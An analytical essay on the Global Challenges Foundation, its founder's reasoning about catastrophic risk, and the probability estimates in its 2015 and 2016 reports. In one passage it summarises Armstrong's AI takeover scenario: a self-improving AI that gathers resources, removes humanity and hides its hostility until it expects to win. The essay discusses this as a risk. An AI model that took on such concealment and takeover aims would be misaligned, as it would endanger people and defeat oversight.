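# The Global Challenges Foundation and its funding of work on catastrophic risk

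## The founder, his money and his diagnosis

The Global Challenges Foundation is a non-profit in Stockholm that tries to reduce the largest risks facing humanity by improving how the world makes decisions about them. László Szombatfalvy, a Hungarian-born investor, set it up in 2012 with a gift of 500 million Swedish kronor (SEK). Since then it has published reports on catastrophic risks, held a prize competition for new models of international decision-making, and paid for research and campaigns to reform bodies such as the United Nations.

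The foundation is concerned with global catastrophic risk, meaning a possible event or process that would do grave harm on a global scale. As a threshold for grave harm, it has used the death of one tenth of the world's population, which today would mean more than 800 million people. The influenza pandemic of 1918–20 falls below that threshold, since it killed perhaps 50 million of some 1.8 billion people, or about 3 per cent. On most estimates, the Black Death of the fourteenth century exceeds it. Existential risk is a narrower class, confined to human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. The Black Death came nowhere near that, because the survivors rebuilt their societies and the population recovered. Global governance means the treaties, organisations and procedures through which states and others make decisions on problems that cross borders, without a world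 government. Examples include the UN Security Council and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty under which states phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

### The investor

Szombatfalvy was born in Budapest in 1927. He began to study law after the Second World War but soon switched to art, at that time the least politically sensitive branch of education, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Laszlo Szombatfalvy, founder and history*. He then became a professional illusionist. In 1956, the year of the Hungarian uprising against the Soviet regime, he fled to Sweden, where he performed magic in refugee camps, attended business school and eventually worked in the finance department of Swedish Shell. He started buying shares in the mid-1960s with SEK 6,000 and resigned from Shell in 1971 to trade full time.

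A share is a claim on a company's future dividends, so its value depends on how fast those dividends are expected to grow and how badly that forecast could go wrong. Szombatfalvy used no fixed formula. He studied the company, its industry and its managers, talked to people in the market, and drew up an optimistic and a pessimistic long-range forecast of dividend growth. He cared most about the company's profit as a share of its own capital, because this limits how much it can pay out and how fast it can grow. A company that earns 12 per cent a year on its capital can pay out all of its profit and not grow, or pay out 5 per cent, keep 7 and grow by about 7 per cent. He looked for low-risk shares that were cheap relative to his forecasts, and he held them for a long time.

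Daily News Hungary's *Swedish businessman of Hungarian origin offers money for anyone establishing the ultimate* credits him with an average return of 30 per cent a year over 45 years. At that rate, SEK 6,000 grows to about SEK 800 million, the same order of magnitude as the billion-kronor fortune that the Swedish press reported in 2013. The growth cannot have been even, though, because he was already worth an estimated SEK 250 million in 1987, when he turned 60 and stopped actively managing his shares.

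Szombatfalvy was already interested in world politics before he retired. Anders Wijkman, a Swedish politician who ran the Swedish Red Cross in the early 1980s, recalls in the foreword to Szombatfalvy's (2009) *The Greatest Challenges of Our Time* that Szombatfalvy telephoned him and offered to help finance a feature film. It was meant to be shown in cinemas worldwide, turn opinion against nuclear weapons and promote a new world order. Szombatfalvy hoped that Wijkman could recruit a director of Ingmar Bergman's rank. Wijkman tried but failed, and the film was never made.

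### Four dangers and a rule for weighing them

The book came out in Swedish in November 2009, and the foundation still offers it for download in six languages. Szombatfalvy says at the start that he is not a scientist. He writes about problems that others had described and handles their uncertainty as an investor would.

Szombatfalvy begins with three "mega-problems", environmental damage, political violence and poverty, and separates climate change from the first because it had become a political issue of the highest level. By environmental damage he means human activity that alters the ecosystem in ways that do people more harm than good in the long run, such as overfishing, the overuse of groundwater and the clearing of rainforest. Political violence covers war, civil war, genocide, forced migration and terrorism, and he worries most about the possible use of nuclear, chemical or biological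 weapons. He does not regard poverty as a direct threat to humanity's survival, but he holds that it was already killing more people than the other problems combined, and that this present suffering matters more than any future risk poverty creates. The problems also make one another worse. Poor people clear forests, the loss of forest speeds up warming, and warming makes food and water scarcer for the poor.

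What surprised him, coming from finance, was that governments negotiated over such things without any published estimate of how likely the worst outcomes were. An insurer handles an ordinary risk by multiplying two numbers:

risk = probability of the damage × size of the damage

Under this rule, a house that would cost 400,000 dollars to rebuild and has a one-in-2,000 chance of burning down in a given year carries a risk of 200 dollars a year, which is the basis of a fair insurance premium before the insurer's costs and profit. Szombatfalvy accepts the rule only for losses that money can make good, and he calls this limit a central point. He describes parents of modest means whose daughter has a rare illness that may kill her. Treatment abroad would cure her, but the debt would lower the family's standard of living for five years. They borrow the money. If the formula governed such choices,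 parents facing a danger of death one sixth or one thirtieth as great would be willing to pay only one sixth or one thirtieth as much. He thinks hardly anyone believes this. When the possible loss is irreplaceable, its size dominates the decision and the exact probability matters much less.

People who fly ignore a small chance of death, so he needs a cut-off below which a probability counts as negligible. He bases it on the crash rate that air passengers would tolerate. Commercial aviation had about one crash per million flights. He argues that nobody would fly if the rate were one per thousand, and he doubts that people would have tolerated more than ten times the existing rate, or one crash per 100,000 flights. From this he derives his rule that when the probability of irreversible harm is above the negligible level, any sacrifice smaller than the potential damage is reasonable.

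He covers climate change most fully. He points out that the danger of a given amount of emissions depends on how emissions translate into concentrations of greenhouse gases, how concentrations translate into warming, and how much warming sets off irreversible events, and that each link is uncertain. For the last link he uses a survey of 43 climate researchers published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. On his reading, the researchers who felt qualified to judge put the chance of losing Greenland's ice at 20 per cent on average if warming up to the year 2200 stayed below 2.7°C, and at 67 per cent if it came to between 4.7 and 8.7°C. Their average estimates for a near-halt of the Gulf Stream were 6 and 34 per cent for the same two ranges of warming.

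He also attempts a much rougher estimate for runaway warming, in which thawing permafrost releases methane, the methane causes further warming, and the process escapes human control. He assumes a bell curve for the critical temperature and combines it with published forecasts of warming. He tells readers to disregard the apparent precision of the result and ask only whether it is negligible, and he concludes that it is not. In 2021, however, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate-science body, judged it very unlikely that methane from frozen deposits under the sea would noticeably change the course of emissions this century. His broader case does not depend on the runaway scenario. He argues that even someone who gives the climate experts only a one per cent chance of being right still faces a greater risk than people accept on the road or in the air.

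That comparison is loose because the chance of a crash is per trip, while the climate figure is the chance, over centuries, of something that can happen only once. People make thousands of trips, so the risk of death that a driver accepts over a lifetime is far higher than the figure Szombatfalvy uses. And if every danger above the cut-off justifies almost any sacrifice, a donor can't use the rule to decide whether to spend the next million on nuclear weapons or on the climate. Szombatfalvy recognises that probabilities above the cut-off still matter, and he insists that reducing a high probability is worth great sacrifices, but he offers no way of comparing one such reduction with another.

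*Global risks*, a page on the Global Challenges Foundation's website, keeps the rule in a milder form. Under this version, both probability and severity matter, and a large enough impact calls for strong political action even when the probability is low.

### Why he blamed the way the world decides

Szombatfalvy traces the dangers to three causes: continued population growth, states that are "far too sovereign", and poor understanding of the problems among politicians and the public. He calls population growth the "basic villain in the drama" and blames it for much of the poverty, deforestation and conflict in the world. His remedies are mostly conventional, among them education, health care, family planning and jobs for women, but he also wanted the public to accept that having more than two children is not a human right. That conflicts with the UN's 1968 Proclamation of Tehran, which recognises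 parents' right to decide freely how many children to have. He warned that world population would double within two generations if growth did not slow, but in 2024 the UN projected that it would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

Sovereignty has a special place among the three causes because, in his view, it blocks the cure for the rest. A government can treat high birth rates, the felling of its forests or its carbon emissions as internal affairs, although the effects reach everyone. The core of the book is an argument in four steps:

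1. Problems that are global in scale yield only to global action.
2. Global action requires decisions that apply globally.
3. Only a supranational body, one with authority above that of states, can take such decisions.
4. No effective body of this kind exists.

Most readers will grant the first two steps, and the fourth is hard to dispute given how narrow the UN's powers are. The third needs the most defence, since states already take joint decisions by treaty. Szombatfalvy answers that voluntary agreements have built-in faults. Negotiations drag on while the problem grows, national interests weaken the result, and a state that breaks its promise faces no sanction. His main evidence is the climate talks. Emissions kept rising after the Rio convention of 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and he calls the Copenhagen summit of 2009 a fiasco.

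His own book contains a counterexample. He recounts how researchers traced the hole in the ozone layer to industrial chlorine and how most countries then banned its release, all without a supranational authority. He says this worked because the danger was imminent and the remedy was cheap. He also credits luck, since the chemist Paul Crutzen, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone, thought that the layer would have vanished over the whole globe if industry had used bromine instead of chlorine. This is a fair reply, but it weakens the third step. It suggests that treaties can work where action is cheap and the threat is plain, and that they fail where some countries must pay heavily for a benefit that all will share, as is largely true of climate change. Whether treaties would fail against other dangers would have to be argued case by case.

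He comes closest to doing so on nuclear weapons. He thought negotiated nuclear disarmament was doomed while states remained fully sovereign. In a world without nuclear weapons, he reasoned, the conventional strength of the United States would leave every rival exposed, so a rival that distrusted American intentions would keep its warheads. He also thought the danger could be removed only by general disarmament together with a peaceful way to settle disputes. He had no faith in deterrence as a permanent arrangement, and he cites the night in September 1983 when Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, disobeyed instructions by not reporting a computer warning of five incoming American missiles. The warning was a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds.

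Szombatfalvy's reasoning about environmental damage, by contrast, is somewhat circular. He rates the probability of catastrophe as very high because the world has no supranational organisation to prevent it, so he already assumes his conclusion about governance when he estimates the risk.

He proposed a global legal order, with an assembly empowered to decide on global questions, international courts to settle conflicts between states, and a supranational law-enforcement body in place of all national armed forces. He rejected a world state on the American model as impractical, given the differences between nations. States would keep their other powers and would not have to be democracies, since requiring democracy would exclude China and end the negotiations before they began. He thought the obvious way to create this order was to fundamentally reform the UN. In the meantime, he asked governments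 to commission a proper risk analysis of climate change from scientists and to aim to cut emissions as far as was reasonable. He distrusted fixed temperature targets because they could give the public a false sense of security.

Szombatfalvy is least convincing when he writes that the disadvantages of such an order are "in theory almost non-existent". If the wrong people gained control of a single force that had replaced every army, nobody outside it would be left to resist them. *12 Risks with infinite impact*, the foundation's 2015 report, lists "future bad global governance" among the dangers. Szombatfalvy was aware of the problem and insisted on "watertight" rules against abuse. If no design proved perfect, he wanted people to compare the risks of the best one available with those of leaving states fully sovereign, and to adopt it only if its risks were clearly smaller. He also conceded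 that he knew of no detailed proposal for such a system, which he called the most difficult real obstacle. The foundation launched a prize competition in 2016 to obtain one.

### The institution he left behind

Swedish press accounts at the time put the gift of SEK 500 million at about half of Szombatfalvy's fortune. Daily News Hungary later valued the gift at about 50 million US dollars, but at 2012 exchange rates it was nearer 75 million. The foundation's pages on its history and organisation do not state its present assets or yearly spending. An endowment of SEK 500 million that paid out 4 per cent a year would provide SEK 20 million annually, or roughly two million US dollars.

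Szombatfalvy chaired the board until he died in August 2022. Five of the seven members listed on the foundation's *Organisation* page come from finance or business, the world in which he made his money. Four of them, including the chairman, Jan Andersson, once worked for the business magazine *Affärsvärlden*, and three worked for the investment bank Alfred Berg. One of these three, the hedge-fund manager Magnus Angenfelt, wrote a book on the world's best investors that includes a chapter on Szombatfalvy. Another member, Mats Andersson, ran the Fourth Swedish National Pension Fund. The remaining two are a labour lawyer and Anna Lindstedt, a diplomat who was Sweden's chief climate negotiator during the talks on the Paris Agreement.

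The secretariat has seven people and works mainly on climate and sustainability, and on "common security". Six outside advisers supply expertise that the board lacks. Richard Gowan, Joshua Lincoln and Natalie Samarasinghe are specialists in the UN and international organisations. Johan Rockström directs the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and David Obura, a coral-reef ecologist, chairs the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity. Jens Orback is a former Swedish minister for democracy. This is a sensible team for an organisation that believes the main problem is how states make decisions. None of the six has a listed background in artificial intelligence or the biology of pandemics. Funders in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money to where it does the most good, have been far more active in those fields than the foundation.

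The Global Challenges Foundation says on its *About* page that its mission is to "facilitate the changes needed in global governance" to reduce catastrophic risks. It does this by publicising the risks and the gaps in their management, bringing researchers and policymakers together, building networks to develop new forms of governance, and pressing for reform. It supports only activities without political or religious affiliation, which still allows a good deal of lobbying on how the UN should work.

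Anja Olin Pape became executive director on 1 July 2026 after six years at the foundation, where she had led its work on the UN's capacity to manage global risks. The foundation's announcement, *Anja Olin Pape appointed new Executive Director of GCF* (2026), lists climate change, biodiversity collapse, nuclear weapons and AI as examples of the risks that concern it. The list omits poverty and population growth, which were prominent in Szombatfalvy's book, and includes AI, which he did not discuss. The foundation's demands have also softened. In 2015 it still described the great threats as apparently insurmountable without an international body that had a mandate to decide. Olin Pape speaks of stronger international cooperation, common rules and capable institutions, which governments could accept without giving any assembly the power to overrule them.

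## The 2015 report on twelve risks to civilisation

In February 2015 the Global Challenges Foundation tried to supply the estimates of catastrophic risk that Szombatfalvy had found missing. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), also circulated as *12 Risks with infinite impact*, lists twelve dangers that could end civilisation or even human life and gives at least one rough probability for ten of them.

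Pamlin was the foundation's project manager for global risks. Armstrong was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed centre at Oxford University that the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed. Armstrong wrote the long chapter that describes each risk. Pamlin supervised that chapter and wrote and edited the rest, including the parts on method and probabilities. Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research organisation, led the literature review. Common Dreams' *This is How the World Ends* (2015) introduced the report as the work of researchers at Oxford, although the probabilities are in a chapter by Pamlin, a member of the foundation's staff.

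### How twelve risks made the list

Baum's review began with a search of academic databases and produced a bibliography of 178 books and reports. It identified 40 surveys that each covered at least three global dangers. The reviewers obtained 22 of these and added ten annual risk reports from the World Economic Forum, which they counted as one survey. They found 34 dangers mentioned in total. Climate change came up in 21 surveys, nuclear war in 18, pandemics in 17 and artificial intelligence (AI) in 11.

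A danger then had to meet two conditions. Some source had to indicate that its impact could be as bad as the end of civilisation, and people had to be able to influence its probability or its consequences. Pamlin compared the resulting list with the priorities of 19 organisations that work on several such dangers, among them the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and the Club of Rome. Finally, he took the list to two workshops in January 2014, one with risk researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute and one with finance and insurance specialists at the London office of Munich Re, a reinsurer. The participants removed nothing and added global system collapse, a breakdown of the world's economic and political order, even though little research existed on how bad it could be.

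This process involved a good deal of judgement, though Pamlin calls it scientific and transparent. At least 13 of the surveys mentioned high-energy physics experiments, more than mentioned AI, but the report gives such experiments no entry of their own. It does include an entry for unknown dangers, which only one survey mentioned. Judgement was probably unavoidable, since the number of authors who discuss a danger is a poor guide to its size.

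Dangers fell off the list on three grounds:

- **Limited impact.** Tsunamis, chemical pollution and past genocides did terrible but regional harm.
- **No effective countermeasures.** Nobody could do anything useful about a nearby gamma-ray burst, for example.
- **Overlap with another entry.** The physics experiments, for instance, went into the entry for unknown consequences.

Population growth, which Szombatfalvy had blamed for much of the danger, also failed the test. Pamlin treats it as a trend that worsens climate change and ecological damage but would not directly harm humanity at any plausible level.

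*12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation* sorts the risks into four classes. Current risks arise from the way people already live and produce: extreme climate change, nuclear war, ecological catastrophe, global pandemic and global system collapse. Exogenic risks, a major asteroid impact and a supervolcano, have causes beyond human control, though people can prepare for their effects. Emerging risks come mostly from technologies that were not yet advanced enough to pose a severe threat: synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI. This class also includes unknown consequences. The global policy class contains only future bad global governance.

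That last entry is remarkable because the foundation was created to strengthen global governance. It covers both the failure to solve solvable problems, such as extreme poverty, and the creation of something worse, such as a worldwide totalitarian state. Pamlin warns that well-meant attempts to reduce the other risks could lead to a destructive system of governance. His own proposal is similarly cautious. He wants governments and others to explore a Global Risk Organisation, starting with a centre that would gather knowledge and draft proposals but have no power to carry them out. This is much less than the assembly and global police force in Szombatfalvy's book.

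### Infinite impact and the threshold before it

In the report, an infinite impact is either the end of all human life or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering from which it never recovers. An infinite impact threshold is a smaller but still enormous disaster that could start a chain of events ending in an infinite impact. Pamlin needs the second concept because he thinks none of the twelve risks is likely to produce an infinite impact directly, and some physically cannot.

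Experts who advised Pamlin suggested the fairly quick death of two billion people as a tentative threshold. That was more than a quarter of the world's population, compared with the one tenth that the foundation has used for a global catastrophe. But the passage on exclusions refers to two billion people "negatively affected", and the section on ecological catastrophe refers to two billion people suffering. By Pamlin's own count, about two billion people were already living in poverty, so these versions set a far lower threshold.

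Pandemics illustrate the two concepts. Armstrong points out that the features of an extremely destructive disease already exist separately in nature: Ebola was essentially incurable, rabies is nearly always fatal, the common cold spreads very easily and HIV stays hidden for years. A pathogen that combined them could kill two billion people and so cross the threshold. Civilisation might still survive. The impact would become infinite only if governments and trade broke down, the survivors lost much of their technical knowledge, and their descendants failed to rebuild or fell victim to a later shock. Rebuilding would differ from the first industrial revolution because the easily reached coal and oil would be gone, but plenty of refined aluminium would remain.

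Pamlin puts the chance of a threshold pandemic within 100 years at 5 per cent and the chance of one with an infinite impact at 0.0001 per cent, or one in a million. These figures imply that only one threshold pandemic in 50,000 would have an infinite impact. He says the gap exists because a disease, unlike a nuclear war, does not directly damage infrastructure or the rest of the ecosystem.

### The probabilities

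The table gives all of Pamlin's figures. The last column, which is not in his report, is his threshold figure divided by his figure for infinite impact.

| Risk | Horizon | Reaching the threshold | Infinite impact | Threshold events per infinite impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme climate change | 200 years | 5% | 0.01% | 500 |
| Nuclear war | 100 years | 5% | 0.005% | 1,000 |
| Ecological catastrophe | 100 years | 0.5% | not available | – |
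| Global pandemic | 100 years | 5% | 0.0001% | 50,000 |
| Global system collapse | 100 years | not available | not available | – |
| Major asteroid impact | 100 years | 0.01% | 0.00013% | 77 |
| Supervolcano | 100 years | 0.002% | 0.00003% | 67 |
| Synthetic biology | 100 years | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Nanotechnology | 100 years | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 |
| Artificial intelligence | 100 years | 0–10% | 0–10% | 1 |
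| Unknown consequences | 100 years | 5% | 0.1% | 50 |
| Future bad global governance | 100 years | not available | not available | – |

The figures for climate change cover a longer period because decades or more pass between emissions and their full effects. This makes them hard to compare with those for the other risks. A 5 per cent chance spread evenly over two centuries would be about 2.5 per cent per century, although most of the danger would presumably come late in that period.

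Pamlin condensed existing estimates into what he calls the best current estimate for each risk, without doing any new modelling. He listed his sources in the endnotes but did not show the calculation. He also rated how well researchers understood the sequence of events, how much data they had and what kind of estimates already existed. Asteroids rate highest on all three. His figure for an asteroid collision with infinite impact corresponds to about one every 77 million years, which astronomers can check against craters and counts of nearby objects.

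The support is weaker for other risks. The endnote on supervolcanoes has a heading for sources but lists none. The sources for ecological catastrophe include conversations with Johan Rockström, who was then on the foundation's board. The figures for unknown consequences are based on a single source, a 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk.

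The report also lists the same survey among its sources for nanotechnology and synthetic biology, but Pamlin's estimates for these are far lower. The survey's median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent from nanotechnology weapons and 2 per cent from an engineered pandemic. Pamlin gives 0.01 per cent for both, which is 500 and 200 times lower respectively. His estimates may well be better, since people who attend a conference on catastrophe are likely to take it more seriously than most. But he does not explain the difference, so readers cannot check his reasoning.

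He also breaks his own rule for which risks belong on the list. At one point he says it includes risks that people know some way of reducing and for which peer-reviewed studies estimate the probability of an infinite impact. His table has no such estimate for three of the twelve.

### Why artificial intelligence stood apart

For AI, the chance of infinite impact is the same as the chance of reaching the threshold, whereas for every other risk with two figures it is at least 50 times lower. Armstrong explains why in his chapter. An AI with human-level skills could become good at computer research, improve itself and end up far more intelligent than people. It would have reason to acquire resources for almost any goal, and unless that goal specified the survival and value of humanity in exhaustive detail, it would be driven to build a world without people. It would turn on humans only if it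 expected to win. An AI capable of bringing down civilisation could also kill the survivors, whereas the survivors of a pandemic would face only its aftermath.

This is a good argument about one kind of AI, but Armstrong also describes others. If extra intelligence brought diminishing returns, there might be many AIs of moderate ability and a danger of AI-enabled warfare, and people might manage to contain an attack by a weaker system. Such events could conceivably kill two billion people without leading to extinction. His own chapter therefore implies that the threshold figure for AI should be somewhat higher than the figure for infinite impact.

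The range is too wide to be very informative. At its midpoint of 5 per cent, AI would be 50 times as likely to cause an infinite impact as unknown consequences, the next entry down, and 500 times as likely as climate change, but at zero it would not belong on the list. Pamlin calls AI the risk people knew least about, describes the available figures as guesses, and says they came from a small group that included many people with a passion for AI. His two sources are the 2008 survey and a 2013 blog post by Alexander Kruel, along with readers' comments on the post.

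Pamlin also thought it impossible to simulate even a simple version of AI. That description is now out of date, because AI systems can write software and prove new theorems. The likelihood of catastrophe is still uncertain, but anyone estimating it can now study real systems, which Pamlin could not.

### Multiplying by infinity

The report starts from the same formula as Szombatfalvy's book, in which risk is probability multiplied by impact. With an infinite impact the formula stops working:

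0.0001% × ∞ = ∞

5% × ∞ = ∞

Multiplying probability by an infinite impact makes every risk on the list equal, however improbable. If governments cut the chance of an infinite impact from nuclear war by 90 per cent, the expected loss would still be infinite. A donor who took the formula literally would have no reason to prefer one risk to another or a good project to a poor one.

Pamlin says he chose the word "infinite" to mark out risks for which the usual economic tools fail, not as a mathematical claim, and he accepts that nothing in reality can be infinite. One of these tools is discounting, in which economists give future losses less weight than present ones. At 3 per cent a year, a loss 200 years away counts for under 0.3 per cent of its size. Pamlin objects that future generations cannot be compensated for an event that prevents them from existing. He adds that Nicholas Stern and William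 Nordhaus, two economists who disagreed about the right rate for climate policy, never discussed an infinite impact from climate change. Stern's rate did, however, include an assumed yearly chance of extinction, which the foundation's 2016 report cited.

Elsewhere Pamlin reasons as if the infinity were real. "No positive gain can outweigh even a small probability for an infinite negative impact," he writes. He imagines a game of Russian roulette in which the player stakes everyone alive and everyone who might ever be born, and he expects most people to refuse to play at any odds. Refusing is easy when the alternative is safe, but he also wants work on AI and synthetic biology to continue, because these technologies could help to prevent an infinite impact as well as cause one. Both continuing the work and holding it back then carry some chance of infinite loss, so the principle can't be used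 to choose between them.

For readers who need a finite number, he offers one. He assumes that humanity will last another 50 million years, that people will live to 100 and that the population will stay at six billion. This gives 500,000 generations and three quadrillion people. He multiplies by 28 million dollars per life, a value that the American judge Richard Posner suggested for catastrophic risks on the basis of what people would pay to avoid a plane crash. The result is 84 sextillion dollars, or 84 followed by 21 zeros. (Pamlin gives 86 sextillion, apparently through a slip.)

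A finite loss makes it possible to rank the risks again, since a risk with ten times the probability has ten times the expected loss. But the loss is the same 84 sextillion dollars for every risk, so the ranking depends entirely on the probabilities, which are the weakest part of the report. The finite figure is also little help in deciding how large the response should be. Even the one-in-a-million probability for pandemics gives an expected loss of 84 quadrillion dollars, about a thousand times the world's annual economic output at the time.

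Pamlin borrows another approach from safety engineering. Engineers plot how often accidents kill at least a given number of people and divide the chart into three bands: negligible risks, risks to reduce as far as is reasonably practicable, and intolerable risks. Some charts also set a number of deaths that is unacceptable at any probability. Pamlin suggests that the infinite threshold could serve as such a limit for the whole world. The limit might help a company developing a new technology rule out any design that could exceed it. It doesn't help a donor choose among the twelve risks, because all of them exceed it, including supervolcanoes, which nobody can eliminate.

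The threshold column avoids this problem, since two billion deaths is a finite loss, but it ranks the risks differently. Leaving aside AI, which has a wide range, pandemics tie for first with climate change, nuclear war and unknown consequences. In the infinite-impact column, pandemics rank below asteroids. Someone concerned mainly with people now alive would use the threshold column, while someone who gives great weight to all future generations would use the infinite-impact column. Pamlin never says which should guide spending. He also gives no figures for tractability, meaning how much progress extra money or work could bring, though he suggests plotting the risks by the technical difficulty of reducing them and the difficulty of getting countries to cooperate.

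### What became of the estimates

Detailed criticism of the 2015 report is hard to find, but a later critique of the field applies to it. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that researchers should state their moral and empirical assumptions openly, adopt newer methods of risk assessment from other fields, and bring more varied approaches and more democracy into their judgements. Pamlin is open about uncertainty but much less open about how he turned sources into numbers. His circle of advisers was also narrow. Eight of the seventeen participants in the Oxford workshop belonged to the institute that hosted it.

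Pamlin accepts that one could call the probabilities too uncertain to estimate, but argues that when nobody offers a figure, governments and companies tend to plan as though the chance were zero. Publishing a rough number at least encourages others to correct it. This is a fair defence of publishing the table, provided that someone does correct the estimates.

The report called its figures "placeholder estimates" and said the next phase of the project would refine them through structured questioning of experts, simulations and fault trees, which are diagrams that break a disaster down into the failures needed to produce it. The foundation does not appear to have published a revised table based on these methods. The numbers are therefore still what one project manager could assemble from the literature of 2014, and are not current estimates. *Extinction of the human species*, a more recent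 review of what could wipe out humanity, gives expert judgements of likelihood where they exist.

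## The 2016 report with Oxford researchers and its extinction statistic

In spring 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation published a second survey of the worst dangers, this time by five researchers based in Oxford. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar et al., 2016) describes the risks, explains how they relate and suggests who could reduce them. Much of the press coverage focused on one claim, that the average person is over five times more likely to die in a human extinction event than in a car crash. The claim depended on a number that its source had assumed rather than estimated, and the Oxford group had to correct the claim within two weeks of the first headlines.

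Four of the report's five authors, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Sebastian Farquhar, John Halstead and Stefan Schubert, belonged to the Global Priorities Project, a policy group that Farquhar directed. The fifth, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Stuart Armstrong had written his part of the 2015 report. The Global Priorities Project was a joint project of the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism, so the 2016 report came largely from the effective altruism movement.

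The foundation's role is harder to establish. It issued the report as the first in a series, but none of the five authors came from its staff, and it does not state on its page about the report what it paid for or whether it shaped the text. In *Existential risk #1*, Symons calls the report a joint project of the foundation and the two Oxford groups. The Global Priorities Project later published the errata, which suggests that the Oxford side was responsible for the numbers.

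### Ranking the risks over five years

The report divided the risks into those that could strike at any time, such as nuclear war and natural pandemics, and those that were unlikely in 2016 but might grow, IFLScience reported. The second group included engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence and failed geoengineering (deliberate attempts to alter the climate). The report also placed the risks on a grid by impact and by likelihood over the following five years. Natural pandemics were in the corner for high likelihood and high impact, according to Skeptical Science's blog post *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

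Five years is close to how far ahead governments plan, whereas Pamlin's percentages in the 2015 report covered a century or two. The shorter period lowers the rating of any danger that builds slowly or depends on future technology. Some journalists also misunderstood it. The Daily Mail reported that killer robots, asteroids or pandemics could wipe out humanity in the next five years, although Farquhar had said that he did not expect any of the events in any given decade.

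The case for putting pandemics first was mostly historical. According to Robinson Meyer's article in The Atlantic, reprinted by the Lebanese news site Naharnet as *Human Extinction isn't that Unlikely*, only two events in the past two thousand years are known to have killed a tenth of humanity. Both were outbreaks of plague, the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian of 541–542, which killed between 13 and 17 per cent of the world's population. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent. Farquhar thought there was some evidence for treating the First World War and the influenza that followed as one catastrophe, but together they killed only about 6 per cent.

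For the near future, the report used the British government's National Risk Register. Big Think quotes the report as giving a chance of between 1 in 20 and 1 in 2 that a pandemic would kill up to 1 per cent of the British population within five years. Covid-19 arrived within that period and had killed about 0.2 per cent of the population by the spring of 2021. The forecast was therefore good, but it concerned an event far below the report's own threshold for a global catastrophe.

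As evidence of the risk of nuclear war, the report cited a false alarm in 1995, when Russian systems mistook a Norwegian weather rocket for a possible attack and Boris Yeltsin had the nuclear briefcase open in front of him. On climate change, Farquhar told The Atlantic that the risk of 6 to 10°C of warming was above 3 per cent even with fast cuts in emissions, and about 10 per cent on a more plausible path. Those odds now look high, since the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 very likely range for warming by the end of the century reached only 5.7°C in its highest-emissions scenario.

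A large nuclear war, a supervolcano and an asteroid would all throw soot or dust into the atmosphere, block sunlight and cool the planet, so most of the deaths could come from failed harvests. Farquhar therefore recommended ways of producing food quickly with little sunlight, which would help after any of the three. He thought many risks also needed their own policies, such as smaller nuclear arsenals and lower emissions, and suggested that democracies appoint an ombudsman or committee to represent future generations. He told IBTimes UK that leaders could manage the risks only by cooperating, a view close to the foundation's own.

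The same five authors and Haydn Belfield developed the political side in *Existential Risk* (Farquhar, Halstead and colleagues, 2017), with support from Finland's foreign ministry. They chose their recommendations from more than 100 proposals, and one recommendation was to develop rules for geoengineering research.

### The arithmetic of the car-crash claim

Meyer's article compares two rates. About one American in 9,395 dies in a car crash each year. Over a lifetime of about 78 years this comes to

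78 ÷ 9,395 ≈ 1 in 120, or 0.8 per cent

For extinction, he took a chance of 0.1 per cent a year. Humanity would then have a 0.999 chance of surviving any one year, and it would survive a century only by surviving every year in it. The chance of extinction within a century is therefore

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095, or 9.5 per cent

On these figures, an American is about eleven times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash. The comparison is slightly unfair because it uses the risk of extinction over a century but the risk of a fatal crash over a lifetime. Over a 78-year lifetime, the chance of extinction would be 7.5 per cent, or nine times the risk of dying in a crash.

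The report's figure of "more than five times" is lower, probably because it refers to a typical person worldwide rather than a typical American. The World Health Organization put road deaths at about 1.25 million worldwide in 2013, or 17 per 100,000 people, and a rate of 0.1 per cent a year is just under six times as high.

The arithmetic is correct, and it avoids the fault in Szombatfalvy's comparison of climate change with flying, but the result depends entirely on the 0.1 per cent figure.

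### What Stern had assumed

That number comes from the review of the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern produced for the British government in 2006. Stern had to weigh the cost of cutting emissions now against benefits to people not yet born. He saw no ethical basis for discounting wellbeing merely because it lies in the future, and he accepted only one reason for doing anything like it, which was that future people might never exist. He therefore multiplied wellbeing *t* years ahead by

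e^(−δt)

where δ is the chance per year that humanity comes to an end. He set δ at 0.1 per cent. Wellbeing a century ahead then keeps 90.5 per cent of its weight, and the missing 9.5 per cent is the figure that reached the newspapers. If he had chosen 1.5 per cent, it would have kept only 22 per cent, and the implied chance of extinction within the century would have been 78 per cent, which he considered implausible.

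This was one part of the discount rate, the rate at which an extra unit of future consumption loses value in the calculation. In his simplest case the formula is

discount rate = η × g + δ

where g is the growth of consumption per head and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. With growth of 2.5 per cent and η at 1.5, the first part comes to 3.75 per cent a year, and δ raises the total only to 3.85.

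Stern did not derive his 0.1 per cent value for δ from evidence about asteroids, wars or diseases, though readers could mistake it for an estimate because he called δ a probability and printed a table of humanity's chances of survival at different values of it. He remarked that 0.1 per cent seemed high, because humanity could hardly have lasted so long if the danger had always been so great. At that rate, it would have had about one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years, and *Homo sapiens* has existed for some 300,000. The figure therefore can't be the long-run rate of extinction from natural disasters, though it may not be too high for a world with nuclear weapons.

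Stern's purpose also makes the number especially unsuitable as a risk estimate. He was arguing for cutting emissions, and a higher δ weakens that argument by giving future people less weight. Erring on the high side would therefore be cautious in his argument, but it would exaggerate the danger in a report on how likely extinction is.

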